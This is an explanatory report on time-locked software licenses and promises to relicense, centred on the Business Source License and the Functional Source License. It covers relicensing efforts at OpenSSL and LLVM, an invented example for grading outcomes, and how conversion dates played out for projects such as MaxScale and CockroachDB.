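# The track record of time-locked licensing and relicensing promises in software

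## Software licenses and promises about future ones

Software firms often announce what they will do with their code later. Some publish a program under a time-locked license, which restricts how the program can be used until a stated date. Others promise never to relicense their software, which would mean publishing new versions under a different license. Some of these firms have relicensed anyway. AI developers make similar promises, such as to publish a model within six months or to hold back a dangerous system.

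Because of copyright law, how far such a promise binds a firm depends largely on where the firm made it. A date in a program's license gives people who have already downloaded the program a right that the firm cannot later withdraw, while a statement in a blog post gives them much less.

### What a license covers

Copyright gives the owner of a program control over who may copy, change and distribute it. A license is the owner's permission to do some of those things, and the LLVM Project (2022) notes that code too trivial for copyright needs no license. The US Copyright Act excludes nonexclusive licenses from its definition of a transfer of ownership (govinfo, *Title 17—Copyrights*), so a firm that has licensed its code to the public still owns it and can license the same code to someone else on other terms.

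*Switching Open Software Terms* (2022), by the lawyer Kyle Mitchell, explains that copyright attaches to "works", not to projects or programs as such. The Copyright Act treats each version of a work as a separate work. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, uses different licenses for different versions. According to its *License* page, the Apache License 2.0 applies to release 3.0 and everything after it, while an older pair of licenses applies to every earlier release, including bug fixes to those releases "no matter when they are made".

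Suppose a firm publishes version 1 of a program under an open license, then publishes version 2, which consists of the old code plus the firm's additions, under a restrictive one. The new terms matter because they govern the additions. *Two Kinds of "Relicensing"* (Mitchell, 2023) makes this point about all the companies that had relicensed by then. Version 1 remains under the open license, so anyone may go on using, changing and sharing it, and may start a fork, a separate project that continues from a copy of the code under new management. In theory a user could also cut the new work out of version 2 and keep the rest under the old terms, but hardly anyone would bother when the last open version is available to download.

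Whether the firm can cancel, or revoke, the license on version 1 depends slightly on the license's wording. The grant in the Apache License 2.0 is expressly irrevocable. The older MIT and BSD licenses do not mention revocation, and the general rule is that whoever grants a license may revoke it at will. But Mitchell argued that open licenses nearly always arise through contracts, and that a party to a contract cannot simply withdraw what it granted. The firm would also have difficulty finding every copy on the internet that still carries the old terms.

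The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects, reached a similar view of version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL). Contributors may refuse to license future work but cannot withdraw past grants, according to its *Conservancy Adds Expanded Section To Copyleft Guide On GPLv2 Irrevocability* (2018). Its lawyers also cited promissory estoppel, a rule that stops people from going back on a promise after others have reasonably relied on it. The guide section, *More detail on Irrevocability of GPLv2*, describes an attempt to revoke the license and then sue a user as "highly unlikely to succeed". These are lawyers' opinions, not court rulings. Mitchell himself wondered whether a large company might send a competitor a revocation notice merely to cause delay, and whether the move to central package repositories has made old copies easier to suppress than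 people assume.

Owners sometimes offer old versions under new terms in addition to the original ones. When version 3 of the GPL appeared, many projects offered their existing releases under either version 2 or version 3, and users who preferred the old terms kept them.

The right to use version 1 is secure, but its value falls with time. Old code accumulates bugs, security holes and incompatibilities, so, as Mitchell observed, the switch to new terms becomes more complete in practice as the firm does more work under them. No common open license promises a next version, let alone specific terms for it, so any assurance about version 2 has to come from outside the version 1 license.

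### Open source and source-available licenses

An open source license lets anyone use, change and share the code for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, maintains the standard definition, a list of ten criteria, and approves licenses that meet it. The two criteria that matter most here are that a license may not discriminate against persons or groups, and that it may not bar anyone from using the program in a particular field, including business (Open Source Initiative, *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*, 2006).

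Open source licenses divide mainly into permissive and copyleft. A permissive license such as MIT lets people build the code into a closed commercial product, and requires little more than that they keep the copyright notice and license text with the code when they distribute it. ("Permissive" is the common term, but the OSI prefers "non-copyleft" because it considers all open source licenses permissive.) A copyleft license such as the GPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release all of it, including their own additions, under the same license.

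The GPL's requirement takes effect when somebody distributes a copy. It does not apply to a company that runs the program on its own servers and sells access to it, because the company distributes no copies. Two later licenses address this gap. The Affero GPL (AGPL), which counts as open source, requires anyone who offers a modified version as a public network service to offer its source code as well. The Server Side Public License (SSPL), which the database company MongoDB adopted in 2018, requires more, and the OSI did not accept it as open source.

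A source-available license lets people read the code but forbids some uses, often commercial ones that compete with the owner. The best-known example is the Business Source License (BSL, identifier BUSL-1.1), which by default bars live business use until a stated date, when an open source license takes over. A license with such a bar fails the OSI's test until that date, however generous its other terms. Richard Fontana, a lawyer who has spent much of his career at the Linux company Red Hat, made a sharper objection in a talk reported in *The exploitation paradox in open source* (Brockmeier, 2026). He argued that source-available licenses are covertly aimed at competitors and benefit from public confusion about what "open" means.

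### Who can change the license

A person or firm that wrote all of the code owns all of the copyright and can publish the next version on any terms. Most successful projects include work by outsiders, though, and each outsider owns the copyright in their contributions.

Companies usually deal with this through a contributor license agreement (CLA), which gives them the rights they need to relicense outside contributors' code. The *Contributor License Agreement* of HashiCorp, a maker of cloud infrastructure tools, is typical. The contributor keeps ownership but grants HashiCorp a perpetual and irrevocable license to "sublicense, and distribute" the contribution. Some projects go further and ask contributors to assign the copyright itself. The Open Source Initiative notes that some agreements let a project move only to another open source license, while others allow any license. Fontana objected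 that both CLAs and assignments are asymmetric, because everyone receives the rights in the open license but only one party can also sell the code on closed terms.

A permissively licensed project can change the terms for new work even without a CLA, as Mitchell (2023) pointed out in *Real and Imagined CLA Overreach*. The MIT license already allows anybody, including the project's own steward, to put MIT code into a product with stricter terms. The steward has to do little more than keep the contributors' notices in place.

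Copyleft code with many owners is harder to relicense, because each contributor has licensed their part on condition that modified versions stay under the same license, and no one party can waive that condition for the rest. Mitchell calls such a project "locked open", and the Linux kernel is the standard example. Dolan (2023) wrote in *How open source foundations protect the licensing integrity of open source projects* that getting all the kernel's copyright owners to agree to the BSL would be impracticable and "perhaps, laughable". Dolan is an executive of the Linux Foundation, which hosts such projects, so the article is partly an advertisement. But it makes the checkable claim that, as of October 2023, no project in a community-focused foundation had ever moved to a source-available license.

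Relicensing existing code takes a lot of work even when few contributors object. OpenSSL raised the subject in *License Agreements and changes are coming* (2015). By March 2017 it had a list of nearly 400 contributors and more than 31,000 commits (individual recorded changes to the code), according to its *Licensing Update* (2017), and it began to email all the contributors. Three months later, about 40% had answered and fewer than a dozen had objected.

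The project accepted that the objectors were within their rights. OpenSSL's *Removing some code* (2017) reports that a script found 86 commits naming them, and that 43 remained after the team set aside duplicates and obvious false matches. The team reread these one by one. Nine mentioned an objector only in a comment, sixteen concerned configuration data that the team had since rewritten, seven were too small for copyright to protect and one was another false match. The team removed the code from the other ten and asked volunteers to write replacements. OpenSSL 3.0, the first release under the Apache License, came out in September 2021 (OpenSSL, 2021), six years after the process began.

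LLVM has taken longer. It circulated a first draft of its new license in October 2015 and adopted it in January 2019, according to the LLVM Foundation's *Community Health & Infrastructure*. The foundation then had to collect agreements covering everything contributed before that date. It got agreements for well over 90% of the code, but a long tail of people and companies had not signed. Contributors had to offer new work under both the old and new licenses until June 1, 2024, the date Beyls gave on the foundation's behalf in *Relicensing next step*. Both projects were moving from one open license to another, and most of their contributors were in favor. A company that needed contributors' agreement to close a project could expect far more refusals.

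### Four forms of promise

A promise about future license terms can take four forms, which differ in who can enforce them and in whether anyone at the firm still has to act. *Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024) gives an example of each. It surveys the practice of releasing software under a restrictive license with a plan to release it under an open source license later. The OSI published the survey with funding from Sentry, which uses such licenses itself.

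The strongest kind of promise about future licenses is a right written into a published license. The BSL names a date in its text, and on that date the open source license applies to that version without any further action by the firm. Like every license, the BSL covers only the version it came with.

A contract or undertaking given to an outside body can also cover versions of the software that nobody has written yet. The KDE desktop depended on Qt, a toolkit for building graphical programs that a commercial company owned. A KDE nonprofit therefore obtained contracts requiring the company, and later owners of Qt, to release Qt versions under an open license within 12 months of any proprietary release. The owner still has to carry out such a promise, but the outside body has standing to complain if the owner doesn't.

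Public statements about future licenses are far more common than binding commitments, and much weaker. The maker of Ghostscript, a program for printing and displaying documents, pledged to release each version under the GPL once it was about a year old, but someone had to prepare and publish each of those releases. In *Introducing a CLA to Open Source Contributions*, HashiCorp said it was "committed to keeping all our open source software licensed under the same license". The same post introduced the contributor agreement that gave HashiCorp the rights to change the license, which it did in August 2023.

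Finally, a firm may repeatedly release source code without ever promising to continue. The game developer id Software released the source code of several generations of its older games, usually without publicly committing to a schedule. Users may come to expect the next release, but the firm breaks no promise if it never arrives.

Schoen and colleagues distinguish releases after a fixed delay from those that depend on an event, such as a newer version coming out, or on a condition, such as finding funding. They add that stated intentions to open the code do not always lead to its release. Conditional promises are the hardest for outsiders to judge, since a firm can say for years that the condition has not been met.

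### How to label the outcomes

Six labels describe how a promise turned out. "Kept on time" means the firm delivered what it promised by the date, and "kept late" means it delivered after the date. "Kept on changed terms" means the firm released something, but with tighter conditions or in a lesser form. "Broken" means the date has passed and the firm has delivered nothing, or the firm has done what it said it would not do. If the firm later delivers, the label changes to "kept late". "Not yet due" means the date or condition is still ahead.

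"Withdrawn for future versions" means that the firm has stopped offering its earlier terms on new releases, while every version already published keeps them. This alone does not break a promise. But if the firm had also said it would never change the terms for new releases, that was a separate promise, and it counts as broken.

Take an invented database company, Marlpit. It publishes version 1.0 on March 1, 2022, under a license that turns into Apache 2.0 after three years. On the same day it announces in a blog post that every later version will carry the same three-year term, and that it will release its backup tool and its administration console under the MIT license by June 30, 2025. On December 5, 2026, its record looks like this:

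| What Marlpit promised or offered | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 becomes Apache 2.0 on March 1, 2025 (license) | The Apache license took effect that day | Kept on time |
| Backup tool under MIT by June 30, 2025 (blog post) | Marlpit released it under MIT on September 15, 2025 | Kept late |
| Administration console under MIT by June 30, 2025 (blog post) | Marlpit released it that day, but barred competing hosted services | Kept on changed terms |
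| The three-year term, as an offer on new releases | Version 2.0, published June 3, 2024, has no conversion date | Withdrawn for future versions |
| Every later version will carry the three-year term (blog post) | Version 2.0 does not | Broken |
| Version 1.5, published February 1, 2024, becomes Apache 2.0 on February 1, 2027 (license) | The date has not arrived | Not yet due |

Version 2.0 has two rows because Marlpit both changed its offer, which it was free to do, and broke a promise. Neither affects people who hold version 1.5. They will have their Apache license on February 1, 2027, even if Marlpit has gone out of business by then.

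## How the Business Source License makes code open on a set date

The Business Source License (BSL) was the first license to include the switch to open source in its own text, according to LWN, a news site for Linux and free software developers. Before then, firms that delayed their open source releases, such as the maker of Ghostscript, had to make a separate release each time.

### From a 2013 proposal to version 1.1

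The idea came from Michael "Monty" Widenius, the original developer of the MySQL and MariaDB databases. In *Introducing “Business Source”*, Widenius and Nyman (2013) complained that more and more companies used open source programs without buying services or contributing code. They wanted a small minority of users to pay for a limited time, while everyone could read, change and redistribute the code from the start. On a date written in each source file, the program would become open source and free for everyone to use.

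In the article, Widenius and Nyman suggested that between one in a hundred and one in a thousand users should pay, because MySQL had done well with about one in a thousand. The price should be between a tenth and a third of what closed competitors charge. They suggested a delay of three years, since one year would lead many customers to wait and more than five would make the program effectively "open core", a model in which a company opens the center of its product and keeps the other features closed permanently. They treated the delay partly as a measure of the customer's risk, because it determines how long customers must keep paying if the company stops developing the product or starts to behave badly. They also noted that the company has to keep releasing new versions, since the paid period on each old one runs out.

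MariaDB, the company behind the database, first used the license in 2016, for version 2.0 of MaxScale, a program that distributes queries among database servers. MaxScale 1.4 had been under the GPL. The new terms, preserved in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Business Source License 1.0*, allowed free production use with fewer than three database servers and set January 1, 2019 as the date version 2.0 would switch to the GPL. In *Introducing MaxScale 2.0 Beta Release*, MariaDB also promised free licenses to active contributors.

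Version 1.0 let the company using it set almost all the terms. MariaDB asked Bruce Perens, a co-founder of the Open Source Initiative, to review it. In *MariaDB Fixes it’s Business Source License With My Help*, he approved of its purpose but not its design. Someone who heard that a program was under "BSL 1.0" could not tell what license they had. The license might change in a month or in the next century. The new license might be any of a hundred open source licenses, or not open source at all, and the restriction until then could be anything.

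Perens and MariaDB agreed on limits, and on Perens's advice MariaDB hired the lawyer Heather Meeker to review the text. *MariaDB Releases Business Source License 1.1* (Meeker, 2017) dates the new version to February 14, 2017. Version 1.1 caps the delay at four years and requires the later license to be compatible with the GPL. It also replaces version 1.0's "Use Limitation", where the company listed what users could not do, with a fixed set of permissions that the company may only add to. MariaDB's *Frequently Asked Questions* assured customers that their terms had not materially changed, which is plausible because MaxScale's short delay and eventual switch to the GPL already met the new limits. The changes mattered for other companies that might adopt the license and for their users.

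### The license clause by clause

Anyone who adopts BSL 1.1 fills in a short header naming the licensor, the licensed work, the Additional Use Grant, the Change Date and the Change License. The rest of the text is fixed. SPDX, the project that gives licenses their standard identifiers, reproduces the text in full in *Business Source License 1.1*.

The license's opening paragraph grants the right, immediately and free of charge, to copy, modify and redistribute the work, create derivative works, and make "non-production use" of it. A developer can fork a BSL program on the day it is released and publish the fork, but the fork carries the same restriction on production use and the same conversion clause.

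The license does not define production. Perens explained it as use in any capacity meant to make money. MariaDB's *Adopting and Developing BSL Software* associates it with an environment that delivers significant value to a business. A charity's public website might count as production under one description but not the other. Some licensors add their own definition. In the ReductStore license that Rust Digger reproduces, production covers every use except developing, evaluating, debugging and testing.

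The conversion clause takes effect on the Change Date or on the fourth anniversary of the version's first public distribution, "whichever comes first". On that date the licensor "hereby grants" rights under the Change License, the open source license named in the header. With this wording, the company makes the grant in the text the user already holds, rather than promising to make one later. Johan Wikman, a MaxScale developer, wrote in the *MaxScale license* (2018) discussion thread that on July 1, 2019 MaxScale 2.1 would become GPL "without any further action needed by anyone".

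The sentence that grants rights under the Change License also ends the original BSL rights, so users cannot choose between the two sets of terms. The new terms will occasionally be more demanding. For example, the BSL does not require anyone who distributes a modified copy to release its source code, but if the Change License is the GPL, a company that keeps distributing its modified copy after the Change Date must start releasing the source.

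Anybody whose use goes beyond the permissions must buy a commercial license or stop. A violation automatically ends the user's rights under the license "for the current and all other versions". Under a literal reading, a violator could also lose the later open source rights, because the BSL grants them. It is unclear whether a court would read it that way. A violator could also try to get a new copy from somebody else after the code becomes open source, since the license's terms also apply to copies received from a third party.

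The last part of the text contains the licensor's undertakings, or covenants. MariaDB owns the copyright in the license text and the trademark in its name. In return for permission to use them, the licensor makes four undertakings:

1. The Change License will be the GPL, version 2 or later, or a license compatible with it.
2. The Additional Use Grant will impose no additional restriction on the standard rights, or the header will state "None".
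3. The header will specify a Change Date.
4. The licensor will not modify the license in any other way.

The licensor makes these promises to MariaDB and to everyone who receives the software, so users have grounds to complain if a company quietly changes the license text. The first promise ensures that code can be combined with GPL programs after it converts. The Business Source License's limits on use prevent this before conversion, because the GPL does not allow extra restrictions. Apache 2.0, the most popular Change License, qualifies because it is compatible with version 3 of the GPL. The licensor can offer other licenses in addition to the compatible one.

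### Additional Use Grants

Without an Additional Use Grant, a business has to pay for any production use of the program. Most well-known adopters allow much more than that, but their terms vary widely.

Some grants depend on the size of the deployment. MaxScale remains free for production with fewer than three servers. According to ScanCode LicenseDB's *emq use grant for bsl 1.1*, the messaging company EMQ allows a single node but lifts that limit for schools and nonprofits that are not seeking commercial profit.

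Other grants depend on what the user sells. CockroachDB, a database designed to run across many machines, moved to the BSL in 2019 so that cloud providers could not sell it as a hosted service without paying. Its grant, which ScanCode LicenseDB also records, allows any production use except a "Database Service", meaning a commercial offering in which outside customers create tables and control their structure. A bank can therefore run CockroachDB on a thousand machines for free. ArcticDB's *Business Source License 1.1* uses the same wording for the investment firm Man Group's database, and ArangoDB's *Business Source License 1.1* permits internal production use but similarly bars commercial offerings to third parties.

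The database SpacetimeDB combines both approaches. Clockwork Laboratories' *SpacetimeDB.Runtime 2.8.0 License Info* allows one instance in production and no database service.

Licensors write the grant in their own words, and they do not always respect the rule that it may only add rights. Source Network's *Business Source License 1.1* for version 0.3 of the database DefraDB contains a grant under which "you may only use" the program for applications connected to the licensor's own network, SourceHub, or to a protocol linked with it. This wording complies with the licensor's second covenant only if "use" means production use alone. If it also includes testing on a laptop, the grant takes away a right that the standard text gives to everyone.

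So the limits Perens obtained made the BSL more uniform at the end of its term than during it. A user of a BSL 1.1 program knows it will be open source within four years, but has to read the header to find out what the license allows today. Schoen and colleagues found the free-form grants hard to compare and did not attempt to classify them.

### The four-year limit

Licensors may choose a delay shorter than four years. MariaDB recommends four years for most software and suggests an earlier date for fast-moving projects that want outside contributions. Of the 16 well-known projects in the survey by Schoen and colleagues, eight set the delay at four years from release, four at three years, and ArcticDB at two. Two more counted by calendar year. Fourteen of the 16 named Apache 2.0 as the Change License.

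The remaining project, a Redis-compatible in-memory database called DragonflyDB, adopted the BSL in May 2022 with a stated delay of five years. A version first published on May 29, 2022 would have a stated Change Date of May 29, 2027. But under the BSL, a version changes license on its Change Date or the fourth anniversary of its publication, whichever comes first, so this one becomes Apache 2.0 on May 29, 2026, a year earlier than stated.

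DragonflyDB could argue that its own header, as the more specific term, overrides the standard text, but the argument would be weak because the standard text expressly anticipates two competing dates and provides a rule for choosing between them. To get a real five-year delay, the company would have had to edit the conversion clause, which the fourth covenant forbids. A company may write a different license with a longer delay, but it cannot call it the Business Source License.

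SpacetimeDB's license has the same discrepancy as DragonflyDB's. The header for version 2.8.0, published in 2026, gives a Change Date of August 2, 2031, but the unaltered four-year clause below it will make that version open source in 2030. In both cases, users who read only the header may pay for a license or avoid the program for up to a year longer than they need to.

### Patches and later versions

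Each version of a program has its own Change Date, but the license does not define "version", so the licensor decides whether a bug fix shares the date of the release it repairs or starts a new period.

Cockroach Labs chose a shared date for CockroachDB. It announced in June 2019 that version 19.2, then "tentatively scheduled" for October 2019, would be the first under the BSL and would switch to the Apache 2.0 license in October 2022. The BSL license text set the date as October 1, 2022. Because this is a calendar date and not a number of years, delaying the release would have shortened the restricted period without moving its end.

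All patch releases in the 19.2 series convert on that same day, so a patch published in April 2021 would have been restricted for only 18 months. The company extended the rule to alpha and beta versions in its *Licensing FAQs*. Version 20.1, planned for April 2020, had its own conversion date in April 2023. Version 19.1 and all its future patches stayed under Apache 2.0. The promise covered only the core of the database. CockroachDB's enterprise features were under a separate license that never converts.

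According to Wikman, MaxScale's maintenance releases at first shared Change Dates, but from version 2.3.13 each had its own. Version 2.3.12 had a Change Date of January 1, 2022, while 2.3.13, the next maintenance release, had one of October 29, 2023. A user who installed 2.3.13 for its bug fixes accepted almost 22 more months of restriction. MariaDB lists a delay of two years for versions up to 2.4.2 and four years from 2.4.3, so that change also came between maintenance releases.

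Materialize, another database company, took this furthest. Schoen and colleagues report that it used a bot to move the Change Date forward every day, so the date in the current code was always four years away. Code published on January 2, 2024 would become open source on January 2, 2028, and code published the next day would follow a day later. Copies that users had already downloaded kept their original dates, but anyone who wanted open source code had to use a copy that was four years old.

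The next table shows what these policies mean for a bug fix published 18 months after the major release it belongs to.

| Project | What gets its own Change Date | Stated delay | Wait before the fix is open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CockroachDB (from 19.2) | Each major release, shared by its patches | 3 years | 18 months |
| ArcticDB | Each version | 2 years | 24 months |
| MaxScale (from 2.4.3) | Each maintenance release | 4 years | 48 months |
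| Materialize | Each day's code | 4 years | 48 months |

ArcticDB has a shorter stated delay than CockroachDB, but its users would wait longer for this particular fix.

A conversion is less valuable when patches have their own conversion dates, because the version that becomes open source lacks the later repairs. Swanhart (2020), in *Nosql language with plugins*, a message to a MariaDB mailing list, complained that old MaxScale versions became GPL but were impossible to use in production, since MariaDB did not add security fixes to them and the license prevented anyone else from copying the fixes. This somewhat overstates the legal obstacle, because users of a converted version may write their own repairs, and MariaDB's become available as the later versions convert. Still, a security hole that MariaDB fixed in a release that converts after four years could remain open in the GPL version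 for years unless someone wrote a separate fix.

Schoen and colleagues reported in January 2024 that most of the projects they surveyed had no clearly visible system for updating their Change Dates, and that in some it was hard to tell which version the license in the repository was meant to cover. Under the clause's wording, a company that adds new code but forgets to update an old Change Date has promised to open the new code on the old date.

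### What the licensor can still change

The licensor keeps control over versions it has not yet published. It can reduce or remove the Additional Use Grant, lengthen the delay up to four years, choose another Change License or drop the BSL. MariaDB describes such edits as "forward-looking only". Cockroach Labs likewise told users that it could not stop a published BSL release from becoming open source, but that a new release could have a new license. In August 2024, the company announced a move from the BSL to another source-available license. *Whither CockroachDB?* (Willison, 2024) summarizes one large user's reaction.

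As the copyright owner, the licensor may open the code of a published version early or sell exceptions to the license. The license gives it no power to postpone that version's Change Date, and the only ground for termination it lists is a violation by the user.

The BSL does not describe its grant as irrevocable. Until the Change Date, protection against revocation rests on the same general arguments that lawyers make for the MIT license and version 2 of the GPL. After that date, protection depends on the Change License. The AGPL, like Apache 2.0, is expressly irrevocable, provided that users meet its conditions.

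No court is known to have ruled on a BSL conversion clause. MariaDB's FAQs and the survey by Schoen and colleagues cite no ruling, although neither is a search of case law and an obscure decision could exist. Even without precedent, the clause has the advantage that users do not have to sue anyone to rely on it. They simply start using the code under the open source license. If the company objected, it would have to bring the case itself, against a defendant holding a written grant in the company's own name.

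A dispute would more likely be about when the four years began or which version they cover. If a company pushes code to a public repository in March and announces the finished release in June, the "first publicly available distribution" could be either event, and the four-year limit would move by three months. If a project publishes changes every day, it is also unclear what counts as "a specific version". Stating a calendar date less than four years away, as CockroachDB did, avoids both problems.

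### The Functional Source License

Sentry, which sells a hosted service for tracking software errors, used the BSL from November 2019 with a three-year delay. In 2023 it also applied the license to Codecov, a code-testing tool it had bought, and drew criticism for calling Codecov "Open Source". That November it moved both products to its own Functional Source License. Sentry's *Introducing the Functional Source License* gives two reasons for the change.

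One objection to the BSL was the length of its delay. Sentry thought the default of four years was so long in software that the eventual opening could look like a token gesture. "It almost might as well be 100 years," the company wrote, and it thought even its own three-year delay was probably too long. DragonflyDB, another adopter of the BSL, had defended the license by saying that it restricts direct competitors "only for a few years".

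Sentry's more serious complaint was that the blanks in the header, above all the Additional Use Grant, made every BSL a different license. A company's compliance department had to review each program separately because it could not approve the BSL once for all of them. Firms that wanted to adopt the license had to draft their own wording. Perens had raised much the same objection to version 1.0, while Sentry's concerned the part that version 1.1 had left open.

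The Functional Source License (FSL) leaves a company almost nothing to fill in. The delay is always two years, and the company picks one of two templates, which make the later license either MIT or Apache 2.0. The company does not write a Change Date in a header, so it cannot state a misleading one. Until conversion, users may do anything except make a "Competing Use", which means using the software in a commercial product or service that competes with the software itself or with another product that the company builds on it.

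Under the FSL, whether a use competes with the company depends on what the company was offering when it made that version available. This protects users if the company later enters their market. Drafters of noncompete licenses had known of this problem for years. Mitchell (2023), in *HashiCorp's New Licensing*, criticized HashiCorp for adding a noncompete grant to the BSL without drawing on that experience, and pointed to PolyForm Shield, a license with a section on new products.

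Sentry designed the fixed terms for companies that sell hosted services, and advised against them for firms that charge customers to run the software on their own machines or to embed it in other products. The Fair Core License, a later variant, serves some of those firms. It keeps the two-year conversion but forbids users from disabling or bypassing the license keys that unlock paid features.

Both licenses keep the BSL's central mechanism. Armin Ronacher, who worked at Sentry, compared this mechanism with developing in private and releasing open source code every two years. Ronacher (2023) pointed out in *FSL* that users in that arrangement have no legal leverage if the developer changes their mind before the next release. Under the FSL, users already hold an irrevocable grant of the later license and "just need to wait".

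## What happened when the conversion dates arrived

The first conversion date under the Business Source License (BSL) was January 1, 2019, when version 2.0 of MaxScale, MariaDB's database proxy, was due to become GPL software. Many more dates have passed, and no licensor appears to have disputed one. It is less clear how much anyone has used the converted code. Two of the license's earliest adopters, including MariaDB, have stopped setting conversion dates for their new releases.

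### The Finally FOSS tracker

The website Finally FOSS lists programs under the BSL, the Functional Source License (FSL) and the Fair Core License as they convert from source-available to open source licenses. Supporters of these licenses say that if a company fails, or takes its product in a direction users dislike, a community or another company can continue developing the converted code. The site exists to collect data on whether that happens.

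For each project, the site records which version numbers were under which license and how long the delay before conversion was. Once a day, a script fetches the project's git tags, which are labels developers attach to a particular state of the code, usually to mark a release. The script adds the delay to each tag's date, drops the tags whose resulting date is still in the future, and publishes the highest remaining version number. It doesn't check the license files, so each entry is a calculation of when a version should have converted.

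In mid-November 2026, Finally FOSS listed 46 code repositories. Thirty-three had used the FSL, nine the BSL and four the Fair Core License. Most of these projects release often, and the site replaces an entry as soon as a newer version matures, so 29 of the 46 dates fell between November 4 and November 16. These are the entries for five of the best-known programs:

| Program | Highest version listed as converted | Calculated date | License and delay | Open source license |
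|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry | 24.11.0 | November 15, 2026 | FSL, 2 years | Apache 2.0 |
| CockroachDB | 23.2.0-alpha.7 | November 16, 2026 | BSL, 3 years | Apache 2.0 |
| MaxScale | 23.08.3 | November 5, 2026 | BSL, 3 years | GPL |
| Materialize | 0.32.1 | November 16, 2026 | BSL, 4 years | Apache 2.0 |
| Redpanda (data streaming) | 23.1.0-dev | November 11, 2026 | BSL, 4 years | Apache 2.0 |

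Because Sentry switched from the BSL to the FSL, a newer version became open source most of a year before an older one. Version 23.11.0, the first under the FSL, came out in November 2023 and became Apache 2.0 two years later. The last BSL version came out slightly earlier but had a three-year delay, so it did not convert until late 2026.

Three of the other rows need correcting. CockroachDB's date is too early, because Cockroach Labs counts the three years from a series' main release, and version 23.2 was still in alpha testing in November 2023. MaxScale's date is too late, because MariaDB set September 21, 2026 for the whole 23.08 series, including patches newer than 23.08.3. Redpanda's version number makes the code look newer than it is, because a "dev" tag normally marks work toward a release. The tagged code is older than a test build of version 22.2.8 that Finally FOSS expected to convert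 ten days later.

Some of the tracker's entries are not conversions. It lists Akka, a toolkit for distributed applications, as converting from the BSL in November 2017, but Akka adopted that license only in September 2022. With a three-year delay, the tag behind the entry would date from November 2014, before any company had used the BSL. The entry for Directus, a content management system, relies on a tag from September 2019, although the tracker's own notes list the GPL as the license for every version up to 9.x. That tag is named 190927A, so the script may have read a date as a very high version number. The dotCMS entry uses a tag from November 2022, but the site's notes start that project's BSL period in February 2025. As of mid-November, the site also wrongly listed HashiCorp's Consul as due to convert on November 21, 2026, based on a tag from November 2022, nine months before HashiCorp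 adopted the BSL.

Without Akka, Directus and dotCMS, six BSL entries remain, and CockroachDB's is premature. SpacetimeDB's also needs checking against the license file, because the tracker uses a three-year delay but the delay in a recent version's header is five years. The site's short notes are also outdated, listing 21.x as CockroachDB's newest open series although three later series have converted.

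The companies' own records are better evidence. An older copy of Cockroach Labs' conversion table listed version 19.2 under the BSL with a conversion date of October 1, 2022, and a later copy lists it under Apache 2.0. Seven more series have reached their conversion dates since, from 20.1 in May 2023 to 23.1 on May 16, 2026. In an answer on MariaDB's page *what is maxscale license policy by all version?*, Ian Gilfillan reported that the license file for MaxScale 2.2 had changed from the BSL to the GPL, but those for 2.3, 2.4, 2.5 and 6 had not.

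### Fedora and MaxScale 21.06

MaxScale 21.06 reached its Change Date on June 3, 2024, and its developers hoped Linux distributions would start to include it. Most distributions will not package software under the BSL. Michal Schorm, a Fedora contributor, asked the project how to treat a program that had converted. *The complexity of BUSL transformation* (Brockmeier, 2024) covers the discussion.

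The question was new to Richard Fontana, who advises Fedora on legal matters. He thought packaging the program was fine in theory but "somewhat risky", since it might be unclear whether a given copy mixed converted files with files still under the BSL. Daniel Berrangé found this problem in the branch Schorm had pointed to, where some files' Change Dates had not yet passed. He presumed that MariaDB set a new date each time it fixed a bug, and noted that a source archive from a fixed point in time would have been easier to judge than a changing branch.

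MariaDB told Schorm that it would like distributions to adopt MaxScale. Berrangé replied, in effect, that the company could settle the matter itself by replacing the BSL notices in the old branch with GPL ones and publishing a new archive with the appropriate bug fixes. Fontana agreed that a program's history under the BSL was no obstacle once it had clearly passed its conversion date. Packagers would just label it with its current license.

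Security fixes were a harder problem. Vít Ondruch asked what packagers should do if MariaDB fixed a security hole in a newer version that was still under the BSL. They could not just copy the fix into the GPL version. Fontana suggested they might write their own, but Berrangé warned that this could be tricky if their patch was identical to the official one. The discussion ended without a plan. Brockmeier expected packagers would have to maintain what amounted to a fork of each converted release, then reconcile it with the next release to convert.

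Readers of the article disagreed about the legal risk. One, chris_se, argued that a fix simple enough to come out identical is probably too simple for copyright, and that more complicated fixes would differ if people wrote them independently. The same reader would not have bet a livelihood on it, though, and wondered what would happen if someone more litigious bought MariaDB. Another reader, jjs, saw a barrier in the other direction: MariaDB could not take outsiders' patches to the GPL version into its BSL versions. (A contributor license agreement would remove that barrier, but only for people who signed one.)

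MariaDB soon did most of what Berrangé had asked for. In *MaxScale Overview*, a talk in Berlin that September, Wikman (2024) announced that MariaDB would support GPL versions for five years and accept contributions. From then on, maintenance releases would keep the Change Date of the first release in their series. MariaDB wanted to get MaxScale into distributions, starting with Fedora.

This reversed the company's earlier practice. When MaxScale 2.0 was still under the BSL, Federico Razzoli asked on a MariaDB mailing list why the company would keep maintaining it after it became open. Someone replying in the thread, *maxscale 2.0 bug fixes*, predicted that MariaDB would do so because it would help adoption and make the BSL more credible. But Wikman acknowledges in a summary of the talk that MariaDB no longer actively maintained MaxScale versions once they became GPL, as Swanhart had complained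 in 2020.

So far MariaDB has kept its promise of support. The *MaxScale 21.06.17 Release Notes* list 18 bug fixes, including one for packages whose license file was a broken link. The *MaxScale 21.06.18 Release Notes* (2024) add fixes for two publicly listed security vulnerabilities. According to the *MaxScale 21.06.21 Release Notes* (2025), the branch was still receiving fixes on September 8, 2025, fifteen months after it converted. If the five years run from the conversion, the pledge lasts until June 2029 and is not yet due.

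Schorm also built a package. His changelog lists several small corrections on August 25, 2024, and the package appeared on Fedora Copr, a service where contributors publish packages outside the official distribution. An automated scan of the source found GPL notices and no BSL ones, but it could not identify the license of 37,369 files. The build shows that an outsider could turn the converted code into a working package, but not that Fedora accepted it.

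### Two, three or four years

MariaDB has published three different conversion delays for MaxScale. Its current license page, *MaxScale*, gives two years for versions 2.0.4 to 2.4.2 and three years for versions 2.4.3 to 24.02. An April 2024 copy of the page gave four years for everything from 2.4.3 onward, and Schoen and colleagues listed four years in their January 2024 survey.

The dates in Wikman's talk fit the three-year figure. MaxScale's recent version numbers stand for a year and a month, and each series converts about three years after the month in its name:

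| Series | Change Date |
|---|---|
| 21.06 | June 3, 2024 |
| 22.08 | September 12, 2025 |
| 23.02 | March 20, 2026 |
| 23.08 | September 21, 2026 |
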